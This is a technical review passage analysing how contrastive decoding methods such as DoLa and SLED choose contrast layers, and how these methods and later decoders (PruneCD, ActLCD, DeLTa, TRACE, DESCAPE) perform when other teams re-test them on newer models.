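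## How the choice of contrast layer changes the result

SLED doesn't need a contrast layer, but DoLa chooses one in two steps. The user first fixes a set of candidate layers using labelled validation data, and the JSD rule then picks one layer from that set at each token. If the largest divergence marks the right layer to subtract, the rule should matter more than the candidate set. Chuang and colleagues tested this by replacing the rule with a fixed layer, a random layer or the word embedding, and by letting the rule choose from all the model's layers.

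### Candidate sets that differ by task

DoLa divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and kept the range with the best validation score. For TruthfulQA, it chose the range by MC3 score on one half of the questions and tested on the other half. For FACTOR, it used the news and Wikipedia parts as each other's validation data. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, it chose the range on a random tenth of GSM8K's training problems. The table lists the chosen ranges, which include only even-numbered layers.

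| Model | Number of layers | TruthfulQA | FACTOR, GSM8K, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 16 to 30 | 0 to 14 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 20 to 38 | 0 to 18 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 40 to 58 | 0 to 18 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 60 to 78 | 0 to 18 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 24 to 30 | 2 to 6 |

The highest range of candidate contrast layers gave the best results on TruthfulQA for every model, and the lowest range gave the best results on every other benchmark. Three of the models also had ranges in between, none of which was best on any benchmark.

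Chuang and colleagues attribute the split to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short and most of their words bear on the fact, so contrasting with the upper layers, where facts supposedly appear, helps most. FACTOR's options are long sentences full of ordinary words, which don't need this contrast. They believe the lower layers handle those words better.

The arithmetic of DoLa gives this explanation some support. On an ordinary word, an upper layer often nearly agrees with the final one, and the contrast can disturb the ranking, as with "in" and "during" earlier. Over a long sentence, these small disturbances add up. In the lowest range, the contrast layer hardly varies. In the CoNLL count, among tokens whose largest divergence fell between layers 0 and 14, 97% of ordinary tokens and 87% of entity tokens had it at layer 0, the word embedding. DoLa therefore probably subtracts the word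 embedding most of the time on long text.

The lowest range of layers may instead suit long text only because subtracting it interferes least with the gain from filtering out improbable tokens. SLED gained most of its advantage on FACTOR just by discarding such tokens, and DoLa's plausibility filter does something similar whichever layer DoLa subtracts.

The split by answer length is less regular in later models. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine decoding methods on four tasks to test how well a model's own probabilities flag its bad outputs. They tuned DoLa's range separately for each task and each quality measure. The table shows the better range for trivia questions, German-to-English translation and code writing. Translation is scored with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and with Comet, a trained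 model that rates translations.

| Model | TriviaQA | Translation (BLEU) | Translation (Comet) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 16 to 31 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 16 to 31 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 16 to 31 | 0 to 15 | 16 to 31 | 0 to 15 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 16 to 31 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 16 to 31 |

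TriviaQA answers are short and factual, so the length explanation predicts that the higher range will do better, but the lower range did better for two of the five models. Code is long, so the lower range should do better, and it did for three of the five. For Llama3-8B, the better range for translation depended on the quality measure. Hashimoto and colleagues don't report how far apart the two ranges scored. If the gap was small, which range did better is close to random in many of these cases.

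### One fixed layer for every token

DoLa-static is a variant that contrasts the final layer with the same early layer at every token. Chuang and colleagues chose that early layer by trying all the early layers on validation data. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the best fixed layer clearly beat the JSD rule in the two smaller models. The second column gives the layers chosen using each half of the questions.

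| Model | Fixed layers | MC1, fixed | MC1, JSD rule | MC3, fixed | MC3, JSD rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30 and 30 | 34.5 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 32.1 |
| 13B | 38 and 38 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 38.4 | 34.8 |
| 33B | 50 and 38 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| 65B | 36 and 72 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 35.7 | 34.3 |

Layer 30 is the last candidate layer in LLaMA-7B, so the JSD rule could have selected it at every token. The rule does worse than always using layer 30 only because it sometimes selects a layer from 16 to 28, whose prediction is further from the final one. This lowers MC3 by 7.9 points and MC1 by about 19 correct answers out of 817. In LLaMA-13B, the best layer is also the last candidate, and the JSD rule gets about 33 fewer MC1 answers right.

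The scoring may explain some of this advantage. With a fixed contrast layer, and leaving the filter aside, an answer's score is the logarithm of one ratio:

$$\sum_t \ln\frac{q_N(x_t)}{q_{30}(x_t)} = \ln\frac{P_N(\text{answer})}{P_{30}(\text{answer})}$$

Scoring with a fixed contrast layer divides the probability of the whole answer under the final layer by its probability under layer 30. If the contrast layer changes from token to token, the denominator mixes several layers, and a word's score can rise or fall just because the layer changed there. DoLa, which picks a layer for each token, might therefore trail a fixed layer by less when generating text, because only the tokens competing for the same position then need a common scale.

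In the larger models, the choice of fixed contrast layer varies with the data used to select it. Selecting on each half of TruthfulQA gave layers 50 and 38 in LLaMA-33B, and layers 36 and 72 in the 80-layer LLaMA-65B. In LLaMA-33B, the fixed layers also gave a lower MC1 score than vanilla decoding (27.9 against 31.7).

On FACTOR, the selected fixed layers were all near the bottom of the model, between layers 2 and 10. They beat the JSD rule in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. None of them was layer 0, which the rule probably picks most often among the low layers.

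The rule did better on the reasoning tasks, beating the fixed layer at all four model sizes on StrategyQA, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and at three of four on GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa "consistently" outperforms the fixed version on these tasks, but at 13B DoLa solved 18.0% of GSM8K problems, while contrasting with a fixed layer 6 solved 19.5%.

The DoLa paper argues that fixed layers are too sensitive to the data, based on two random samples of GSM8K, each a tenth of the data. With LLaMA-7B, layer 10 was best on the first sample and layer 2 on the second, where layer 10 did worse. DoLa's dynamic layer selection, using the lower range, came close to the best fixed layer on both. However, the two samples contain the same kind of problem, so the shift probably reflects chance. At an accuracy near 10%, sampling error on some 700 problems is about one percentage point, and the best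 of many similar layers will often have come first by chance. A stronger argument for dynamic selection is that it needs only two to four validation runs, compared with 16 to 40 for a search over single layers.

### Contrasting with the word embedding

The DoLa paper also includes a variant that always subtracts the readout of the embedding layer (layer 0), which reflects only the last input token. Each table cell gives the TruthfulQA scores for vanilla decoding, this variant and full DoLa. The percentages show how much of DoLa's gain over vanilla decoding the variant achieves.

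| Model | MC2 | Share of gain | MC3 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.6 / 61.7 / 63.8 | 91% | 19.2 / 30.1 / 32.1 | 84% |
| 13B | 43.3 / 62.3 / 64.9 | 88% | 20.8 / 30.2 / 34.8 | 67% |
| 33B | 49.5 / 61.1 / 62.3 | 91% | 24.2 / 31.1 / 34.0 | 70% |
| 65B | 46.9 / 63.6 / 64.6 | 94% | 22.7 / 31.2 / 34.3 | 73% |

About nine tenths of the MC2 gain comes from subtracting the readout of the embedding, which no layer has processed yet. This fits poorly with the idea that DoLa isolates the knowledge that the late layers add. On that account, the contrast layer should already reflect the question and favour a tempting wrong answer, such as Seattle for the capital of Washington State. The embedding can't do this because its readout depends only on the last token, so every question that ends in "is" gives the same readout.

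The embedding readout can at most reflect which words tend to follow the last token. If it did this perfectly, DoLa's score for a token $x$ would be

$$\ln\frac{q_N(x \mid \text{all the text so far})}{q_0(x \mid \text{last token})}$$

Contrasting the final layer with the embedding layer measures how much the rest of the text raises the probability of $x$ beyond what the last word alone suggests. It favours words that are unusual in general but fit the context. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Washington is", and the embedding of "is" gives Seattle a probability of 0.00008 and Olympia 0.00001, because Seattle is the more common word. If the final probabilities are 0.5 for Seattle and 0.4 for Olympia, the ratios are 6,250 and 40,000, so the contrast ranks Olympia first even though no layer lacked the fact.

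Subtracting the embedding layer's prediction can favor less well-known answers. This would hurt on a question about the capital of Georgia, because Atlanta is both the capital and the state's best-known city. If the final layer gave Atlanta a probability of 0.5 and Savannah 0.4, the subtraction could turn a right answer into a wrong one. TruthfulQA contains many questions where the preference helps, because its creators looked for popular false answers.

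Most of the MC2 gain may come from a difference in scoring rather than from contrasting layers, since DoLa's scores omit the final softmax and the vanilla scores include it. In different parts of the SLED paper, Zhang and colleagues report vanilla LLaMA-2 scores with and without the softmax. The DoLa figures below also omit the softmax, and come from results that DoLa's first author supplied to Zhang and colleagues.

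| LLaMA-2 model | Vanilla MC2, with softmax | Vanilla MC2, without softmax | DoLa MC2, without softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 43.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| 13B Base | 44.3 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| 70B Base | 53.6 | 61.1 | 60.3 |

Dropping the softmax from vanilla decoding reproduces 86% of DoLa's apparent MC2 gain on LLaMA-2 7B and 94% on 13B, and it scores higher than DoLa on 70B. The embedding test used the original LLaMA, so these percentages don't carry over exactly, but much of the embedding variant's MC2 gain probably comes from the same change. MC2 is therefore a poor test of which layer to subtract, since it rises by a similar amount with any layer or with none.

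The remaining differences favour the upper layers on TruthfulQA. DoLa's MC3 is 2.0 to 4.6 points higher than the embedding variant's, and at 7B the fixed layer 30 is 9.9 points higher. All of these scores omit the softmax, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with vanilla decoding. The contrast therefore becomes more useful on short answers somewhere between the bottom of the model and its upper layers. This could be because the upper layers' readout favours popular misconceptions, as Chuang and colleagues propose, or because it has learned the grammar of the answer and no longer distorts it.

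### Layers chosen at random

To check the JSD rule, Chuang and colleagues ran DoLa on FACTOR with a randomly chosen contrast layer. Each cell gives the scores for the news and Wikipedia parts.

| Model | Vanilla | Random layer | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3 / 58.6 | 60.0 / 59.6 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| 13B | 61.1 / 62.6 | 53.8 / 54.8 | 62.5 / 66.2 |
| 33B | 63.8 / 69.5 | 61.4 / 66.1 | 65.4 / 70.3 |
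| 65B | 63.6 / 72.2 | 62.1 / 67.2 | 66.2 / 72.4 |

The accompanying summary describes the random variant as worse than vanilla decoding, but this holds only for the three larger models. At 7B, random layers beat vanilla decoding on both parts, by 1.7 and 1.0 points. Those gains are about the size of the sampling error, so they don't establish that random layers help.

The losses elsewhere are larger, up to 7.8 points at 13B, which shows that a badly chosen layer can lower scores substantially and that the JSD rule avoids this. A random layer is a weak baseline, though, because it changes arbitrarily at every token and adds noise to every sentence's score. The fixed layers are a harder test, and they beat the rule in most comparisons on this benchmark. Together, the two experiments suggest that a stable and fairly low contrast layer works well on FACTOR, and that the rule does well here partly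 because it usually stays near the bottom.

### Why a larger candidate set can hurt

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a larger divergence meant a better contrast layer, adding candidate layers could not lower the score, because a larger set can only raise the largest divergence or leave it unchanged. Adding layers does lower the score, which they call paradoxical, and they see a "fundamental flaw" in the method.

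In DoLa's experiments, letting the rule choose among all the even-numbered early layers instead of the upper range lowered MC3 on TruthfulQA at every model size, by 0.9 points at 7B and by 2.6 to 3.8 points in the larger models. The other scores were mixed, and MC1 at 13B rose from 28.9 to 30.5.

With the full set of candidate layers, MC3 was 31.2, 31.0, 30.7 and 31.7 from the smallest model to the largest. With the embedding alone, it was 30.1, 30.2, 31.1 and 31.2. The two variants never differ by more than 1.1 points, probably because the largest divergence is usually at layer 0, so the rule usually picks the embedding even when it can choose other layers.

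The damage can be much greater on GSM8K. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' own runs, in which DoLa chose the contrast layer from all the early layers, with results they received from DoLa's first author, in which it chose from a subset.

| LLaMA-2 model | Vanilla | DoLa, subset of early layers | DoLa, all early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 14.0 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| 13B Base | 28.7 | 28.8 | 18.9 |
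| 70B Base | 56.3 | 56.9 | 43.4 |

Using the full set loses about 130 correct answers out of 1,319 at 13B and nearly 180 at 70B. Part of the drop may come from the repetition penalty, which Zhang and colleagues did not use but the other runs may have. At 7B, the full set does no harm. This seems inconsistent with Zhang and colleagues' statement that, for the same model, using all 32 layers did worse than using layers 0 to 15. They based that statement on a tenth of GSM8K, which is too little data to resolve differences of about a point.

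The layer whose prediction diverges most from the final layer's is not always the best one to subtract, but divergence can still be a useful guide among layers of similar depth. Layers at different depths can diverge for different reasons. A layer near the top may differ because the model has just changed its answer, while the embedding layer differs because its prediction is based on only one token. A layer that spreads probability evenly across many tokens also diverges from any confident prediction. The candidate range therefore has to be restricted so that such different layers are not compared with each other. The user chooses this range with labelled examples, which show where the useful differences lie, and divergence is only used to pick a layer within it.

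SLED is much less sensitive to the layers it uses. On a tenth of GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found that using all 32 layers worked better than using either half, and that even a single layer gave good results. They conclude that SLED does not benefit from selecting layers.

This stability is partly because SLED moves each logit by at most the evolution rate, which limits how much any layer can help or hurt. For this model, SLED gained only about one point over vanilla decoding on the full GSM8K test, so any difference between layer sets on a tenth of the problems would be either smaller still or due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also cite an appendix as evidence that partial layer sets work, but the two variants there change how SLED combines the layer differences, not which layers it uses.

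### Other ways to choose the layer

Since distance from the final layer can mislead, one alternative is to judge an early readout by its own properties, such as entropy. Das and colleagues use entropy to guide the choice of layer in their extrapolating decoder. A nearly uniform readout has almost the maximum entropy, so an entropy limit would exclude the layers that the JSD rule tends to prefer only because their readouts are far from the final layer's.

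Choosing the contrast layer by entropy can also fail. In models like MPT-7B, the layer 0 readout nearly returns the input token, so its entropy is close to zero and a rule that looked for confident early predictions would pick it. That prediction is useless as a contrast because the model would rarely repeat the input token anyway. An entropy rule also can't find a good layer if none exists, which may be the case for the nearly uniform readouts in *PruneCD*.

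When the answer is in a non-Latin script but an early layer predicts Latin letters, as in the transliteration experiments, the early prediction is far from the final one, so the JSD rule favours that layer. Subtracting its prediction mainly penalises Latin-letter tokens, which the plausibility filter has usually removed already. The order of the remaining candidates then depends on tiny early probabilities that are little help in judging which candidate is true.

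Zhu and colleagues attributed DoLa's poor results on non-English tasks to a mismatch between the language of the early-layer prediction and the language of the answer. Instead of stopping the model early, they skip language-agnostic layers and still run the top ones, which makes the weaker prediction more likely to be in the language of the answer.

The first obstacle to applying DoLa to a new task is finding validation data for choosing the range of candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues had none for their 80 chatbot questions, so they reused the range that had worked for GSM8K. A few hundred labelled examples help only if accuracy differs a lot between ranges. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, larger than most of DoLa's gains outside TruthfulQA.

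The experiments support some defaults. The candidate set should cover only part of the model's depth, and it should leave out layer 0 when the embedding and the output head share weights. For long outputs, the lower range is the safer starting point, with the repetition penalty that DoLa's reasoning results relied on. For short factual answers, the upper range did best in all five models that Chuang and colleagues tuned on TruthfulQA, but in only three of the five that Hashimoto and colleagues tuned on TriviaQA. The last candidate layer is also worth trying as a fixed contrast, since it beat the JSD rule on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions in both of the smaller LLaMA models.

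## Re-tests and later decoders on newer models

The team that built DoLa reported its gains on LLaMA models released in 2023. Most tests by other teams appear in papers that propose a rival decoder and use DoLa and SLED as baselines. These teams have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines, so one poor DoLa score is weak evidence, though similar scores from several teams are stronger evidence.

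Four papers on later decoders report their own runs of the baselines. *PruneCD* proposes the decoder of that name, and *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* proposes ActLCD. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates the logits beyond the final layer, and *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decoder called DESCAPE. The main results of *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) include no runs of DoLa or SLED, and the paper instead quotes DoLa scores from the ActLCD and DeLTa papers.

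### DoLa and SLED in other hands

Each cell gives the scores for vanilla decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order, or only the first two where the team did not run SLED. The first column names the decoder each paper proposes. A dagger (†) marks a DoLa score that was at or below the vanilla score before rounding. The TriviaQA scores for PruneCD and DESCAPE are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference.

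| Paper | Model | DoLa's candidate set | TruthfulQA Truth\*Info | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActLCD | Llama-3.1-8B | Lower or upper half | 28.0 / 40.8 / 27.5 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 67.4 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 56.7 | – |
| ActLCD | GLM-4-9B-Chat | Lower or upper half | 56.1 / 48.4† / 41.9 | 69.6 / 67.4† / 70.5 | 60.1 / 57.0† / 61.0 | – |
| ActLCD | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Lower or upper half | 37.9 / 51.8 / 38.0 | 73.5 / 71.0† / 73.4 | 53.2 / 51.1† / 53.5 | – |
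| ActLCD | Gemma-2-9B-it | Lower or upper half | 28.1 / 41.8 / 29.4 | 74.8 / 73.5† / 74.9 | 82.1 / 81.2† / 82.9 | – |
| ActLCD | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | Lower or upper half | 42.4 / 44.7 / 39.8 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 66.2† / 69.0 | – |
| PruneCD | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Better half | 37.3 / 52.6 | 75.4 / 73.4† | 77.2 / 78.2 | 66.3 / 65.4† |
| PruneCD | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Better half | 37.9 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 68.5 | 66.0 / 66.4 | 51.8 / 51.8† |
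| PruneCD | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Better half | 37.6 / 51.2 | 59.2 / 60.4 | 35.9 / 36.4 | 33.6 / 33.7 |
| PruneCD | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Better half | 59.8 / 71.2 | 73.7 / 71.0† | 51.6 / 50.5† | 64.9 / 64.4† |
| DeLTa | Qwen2.5-7B | Lower half | 64.1 / 62.9† | 76.9 / 73.8† | 78.7 / 76.3† | 39.1 / 41.9 |
| DeLTa | Qwen2.5-7B | Upper half | 64.1 / 55.0† | 76.9 / 67.7† | 78.7 / 67.9† | 39.1 / 33.6† |
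| DeLTa | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Lower half | 53.8 / 42.9† | 65.3 / 69.3 | 31.0 / 33.4 | 51.3 / 53.2 |
| DeLTa | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Upper half | 53.8 / 42.9† | 65.3 / 71.3 | 31.0 / 33.7 | 51.3 / 53.3 |
| DeLTa | Llama-3.1-8B | Lower half | 44.0 / 48.2 | 64.0 / 66.4 | 42.8 / 46.1 | 50.0 / 53.2 |
| DeLTa | Llama-3.1-8B | Upper half | 44.0 / 48.5 | 64.0 / 64.9 | 42.8 / 45.9 | 50.0 / 53.1 |
| DESCAPE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not in main text | 44.4 / 39.3† / 42.5 | – | – | 54.6 / 49.4† / 56.6 |
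| DESCAPE | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Not in main text | 41.6 / 43.0 / 43.3 | – | – | 54.4 / 51.8† / 53.1 |
| DESCAPE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not in main text | 39.7 / 34.3† / 41.7 | – | – | 56.0 / 45.8† / 52.6 |
| TRACE | GLM-4, Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Copied, not run | 56.1 / 48.4†; 53.8 / 42.9† | – | – | – |

Excluding the copied scores, DoLa does no better than vanilla decoding in 28 of 61 comparisons. The DeLTa rows make DoLa look better than it is, because He and colleagues probably sampled the vanilla answers instead of taking the most probable token each time. In their tests, the plausibility filter alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 78.7% to 81.6% on GSM8K, but the filter cannot change scores under greedy decoding. Across three models and five benchmarks (the four above and Natural Questions), the better of DoLa's two halves scored below the filter alone in 10 of 15 comparisons. Without the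 DeLTa rows, DoLa does no better than vanilla in 19 of 37 comparisons.

Two teams tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on reasoning, and both found that DoLa lowered StrategyQA scores by about 2.6 points and GSM8K scores by one to two. These results are the closest to a replication in the table, but both teams used Hugging Face's implementation of DoLa, which departs from the textbook method. Across all nine greedy runs on GSM8K, DoLa lowered the score by 0.9 to 4.2 points in five and raised it by at most one point in the other four.

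On TruthfulQA's written answers, DoLa still produces large gains in some runs, but two teams got opposite results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 15-point gain in the PruneCD runs and a five-point loss in the DESCAPE runs. Refusals may explain the difference. The PruneCD prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and only 42% of the model's answers without DoLa were informative, compared with 70% in the DESCAPE runs. With DoLa, the informative share in the PruneCD runs rose to 66%, while the truthful share fell from 89% to 79%.

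If we assume that every uninformative answer is a refusal and so counts as truthful, we can check whether the answers also became more accurate. With DoLa, the share of informative answers that are truthful then falls from 73% to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 66% to 62% for the 3B model. It rises from 48% to 52% for the 1B model and from 72% to 76% for Mistral. The original LLaMA models gained about 13 points on a similar calculation. In the newer Llama models, most of DoLa's gain seems to come from answering more questions. The combined scores in the PruneCD and ActLCD papers are the truthful percentage multiplied by the informative percentage, so they aren't comparable with the DoLa paper's scores.

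DoLa's multiple-choice gains also disappeared in the PruneCD runs. It lowered MC2 by 0.3 to 2.2 points and MC3 by 0.4 to 4.0 points on all four models, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported MC2 gains of 13 to 23 points. This fits the earlier finding that most of the original MC2 gain came from omitting the softmax.

SLED does no better when other teams test it. In eight runs on TruthfulQA's written answers, it changed the combined score by −14.2 to +2.0 points, compared with gains of 10 to 29 points in its creators' LLaMA-2 tests. The ActLCD team probably kept the settings it had tuned on GSM8K, which would put SLED at a disadvantage on TruthfulQA. SLED is sensitive to these settings, and raising the evolution rate from 2 to 3 cut Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 56.7% to 36.7%. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the results table gives SLED 69.0%, although the team's own search had found a setting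 that scored 70.4%, one problem more than vanilla decoding.

Apart from *Steering off Course* and the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, few studies re-test these decoders without also proposing a new one. The four papers ran DoLa only on models released by the end of 2024, with at most 22 billion parameters (the code model Codestral-22B). Evidence on newer and larger models is therefore limited, and much of what exists for SLED comes from its creators.

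### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

PruneCD is motivated by DoLa's nearly flat early readouts. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the JSD rule also chose the lowest candidate layer regardless of the token. This was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the layers and layer 0 when they were the lower half.

PruneCD instead builds its weaker prediction by skipping a few middle layers and running all the rest, including the last ones. To find which layers to skip, it removes one layer at a time and measures how far the MC1 score on TruthfulQA drops. It then skips the layers whose removal did the most damage, for example layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. Each token's score is

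$$\ln p_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \ln p_{\text{pruned}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction. DoLa's fixed strength corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. PruneCD uses 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 on other questions, where it changes the prediction much less.

PruneCD's most striking result is a rise in Truth\*Info from 37% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of this gain is an artefact of the judges. The model often writes "I have no comment" and then explains why it is uncertain, and the judges count such answers as both truthful and informative. TruthfulQA also has no separate validation set, so the layer search probably used some of the test questions.

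The GSM8K results are better evidence because that benchmark was not used to choose the layers. With one fixed setting for all tasks, PruneCD gained 4.3 points on the 8B model, 3.5 on the 3B model and 2.1 on the 1B model. PruneCD scored above vanilla decoding in all 18 comparisons, while DoLa, also with a fixed candidate set, scored at or below it in 10. But the gains on factual questions were tiny. Even when tuned separately for each benchmark, PruneCD answered only about 55 more of TriviaQA's 11,313 questions correctly on the 8B model.

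### Contrasting only at some tokens

On easy tokens, DoLa's contrast can only make the prediction worse, so ActLCD trains a small policy to choose, for each token, between the contrast and the final layer's ordinary prediction.

To make training data, the team had GPT-4o compare model answers with reference answers and mark the false parts. The tokens in those parts were labeled as places to apply the contrast. The policy takes the layers' hidden states and logits as input. It first learns to imitate these labels, and reinforcement learning then trains it to maximize the total reward over a whole answer. The reward is +1 for contrasting at a marked token, +2 for leaving an unmarked token alone, −1 for an unnecessary contrast and −5 for a missed one. The labels assume that the contrast would have corrected each false token, but the training never checks this, and the tests on confident errors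 showed that it often would not.

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* reports that its method, ActLCD, beat vanilla decoding on StrategyQA and GSM8K for all five models, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. On LongFact, which scores the individual facts in long answers, the change ranged from −1.5 to +3.3 points on 120 prompts. The TruthfulQA gains, up to 19.8 points, are harder to trust because the annotation prompts contain that benchmark's questions and reference answers. The policy may have learned from questions that also appear in the test.

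A simpler rule that applied the contrast only where the model was confident gave lower StrategyQA accuracy than vanilla decoding in 12 of 15 combinations of model and threshold.

The same paper also tested how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. DoLa increased the rate in 10 of 18 comparisons. For the code model CodeGemma, it rose from 12.9% to 22.4% on JavaScript tasks. ActLCD reduced the rate in 17 of the 18, so when to contrast seems to matter at least as much as the contrast itself.

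### Extending the trend past the final layer

DeLTa treats a token's logits at successive layers as a time series, fits a straight line to them from a chosen middle layer to the final one, and extends the line to a virtual layer past the end. Suppose Seattle's logits at layers 30, 31 and 32 are 10.0, 10.2 and 10.1, and Olympia's are 7.0, 8.5 and 10.0. Seattle's logit is slightly higher at the final layer, but the fitted lines give 10.2 for Seattle and 11.5 for Olympia at a virtual layer 33. A false answer with the same upward trend would also be boosted, so DeLTa shares DoLa's main weakness.

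He and colleagues support the straight line with $R^2$, which reaches about 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B when they fit only layers near the top. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a line through two points always fits perfectly, and $R^2$ tends to rise with fewer fitted layers whether or not the logits follow a trend.

He and colleagues write that DeLTa extracts factual knowledge beyond filtering, citing Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 39.1% to 44.1% on TriviaQA, but the filter-only baseline also reached 44.1%. DeLTa did not beat the filter in any of six comparisons on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It did add 2.8 to 6.1 points on StrategyQA and up to 2.4 on GSM8K, so the extrapolation may help with reasoning more than with recall. DeLTa also made Llama-3.1-8B about five times slower per token.

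### Letting the direction vary

DoLa, SLED and DeLTa all favour tokens that gain support in the late layers. Ranade argues that a method can't work by always favouring tokens that gain support, or always favouring those that lose it, because the last layers sometimes demote a true answer that had been leading. On one TruthfulQA question, the true answer led in Qwen3-14B at every layer except the final one, which switched to the false answer "21 years old". This is the overwriting described earlier, but a single case can't show how common it is.

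TRACE chooses the correction separately for each question. It works only on multiple-choice questions, because it needs the possible answers in advance. It scores every answer at every layer by its average log-probability per token, then checks how the ranking changes with depth. If the layers disagree in several directions at once, TRACE may adopt the ranking from the layer that most clearly favors one answer. Otherwise, it uses a ratio computed from the model's weights to choose between mixing the final scores with a summary of several layers and using the scores at layer 0.

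Across 15 models and three benchmarks, TRACE raised MC1 by 12.3 points on average and did not lower it in any of the 45 combinations. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval, which test whether models prefer correct answers and summaries to hallucinated ones. The models include Gemma 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120B, which are newer than those in the table above. Two details make me doubt that the gains reflect knowledge inside the models.

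TRACE can fall back to layer 0 for six of the models. The layer-0 readout depends only on the latest token, so an answer's score hardly depends on the question. Yet Phi-4-Reasoning's MC1 score on HaluEval summaries rose from 26% to 56%. If each item offers one correct and one hallucinated summary, as in HaluEval's original design, guessing would score 50%, and TRACE's rules would send every item to the layer-0 fallback for this model. The gain would then come from differences in wording between the correct and hallucinated summaries.

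The other is the choice of layers. Ranade uses layers at the same relative depths for all models: 0.2692, 0.5769 and 0.8461. These are 7/26, 15/26 and 22/26, which suggests that he chose them on a 26-layer model. Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers and shows the largest gain on either metric, including 47 points of MC1 on HaluEval summaries.

### Treating a very large gap as a warning

DESCAPE reverses DoLa's logic for the largest gaps. Ryu and colleagues switch off the feed-forward networks in a run of neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of a token falls:

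$$\delta(x) = \ln p(x) - \ln p_{\text{ablated}}(x)$$

This score has the same form as DoLa's, with a damaged model in place of the early readout. The method picks the run of layers that matters most for correct answers, which was layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. The signal was high on names, numbers and answers, and near zero on function words. In all three models, very high values were more common on hallucinated tokens than on other tokens. If those other tokens include function words, part of the difference reflects the type of token and not its truth.

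A small trained network estimates $\delta$ so that the model doesn't have to run twice. A beam search keeps the five best partial answers at each step. It gives a bonus to tokens with an estimate between 0.5 and 3.0 and a penalty to tokens above 3.0. A value of 3.0 means that the ablation cuts the token's probability about twentyfold. DoLa would rank a token with a gap that large above its rivals if it passed the filter.

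The results don't show which approach is right. On FActScore, which checks the individual facts in generated biographies, Llama 3.1 rose from 47.1 to 67.2, but Mistral gained only 0.9 points and Qwen2.5 only 0.1. On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE's lead over the next-best method was 0.1 points for Mistral and Qwen2.5, or about one question. The estimated signal also beat the real one it was trained to copy by 0.1 to 1.8 points, so differences of that size are probably noise. All five of these papers use TruthfulQA, and with so many methods compared on nearly the same 800 or so questions, some will come out ahead by luck.

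### Effects on a model's confidence

A decoder can also change how well a model's confidence scores flag its errors. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this by discarding the outputs the model was least confident in and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. They scored this improvement relative to the improvement from discarding the worst outputs first, so a perfect score is 100. The score can be negative when the model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

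They measured confidence in two ways, by the probability of the whole output and by the average entropy of the token predictions. The table averages the scores over seven combinations of task and quality measure, covering questions, summaries, translation and code. (The averages printed in the paper for Llama2-7B-Chat don't match its individual scores, so the table uses the latter.)

| Model | Probability, vanilla | Probability, DoLa | Entropy, vanilla | Entropy, DoLa |
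|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 24.6 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 23.6 | 19.7 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 30.5 | 30.8 | 26.8 | 25.4 |

DoLa made the confidence scores worse in five of six cases, with the largest losses on translation. On trivia questions, the task closest to factual recall, it changed the score by less than two points in every case. DoLa also made the models look more certain. On TriviaQA, the average entropy for Llama3-8B-RLHF fell from 0.80 to 0.41, a larger drop than better answers alone would explain.

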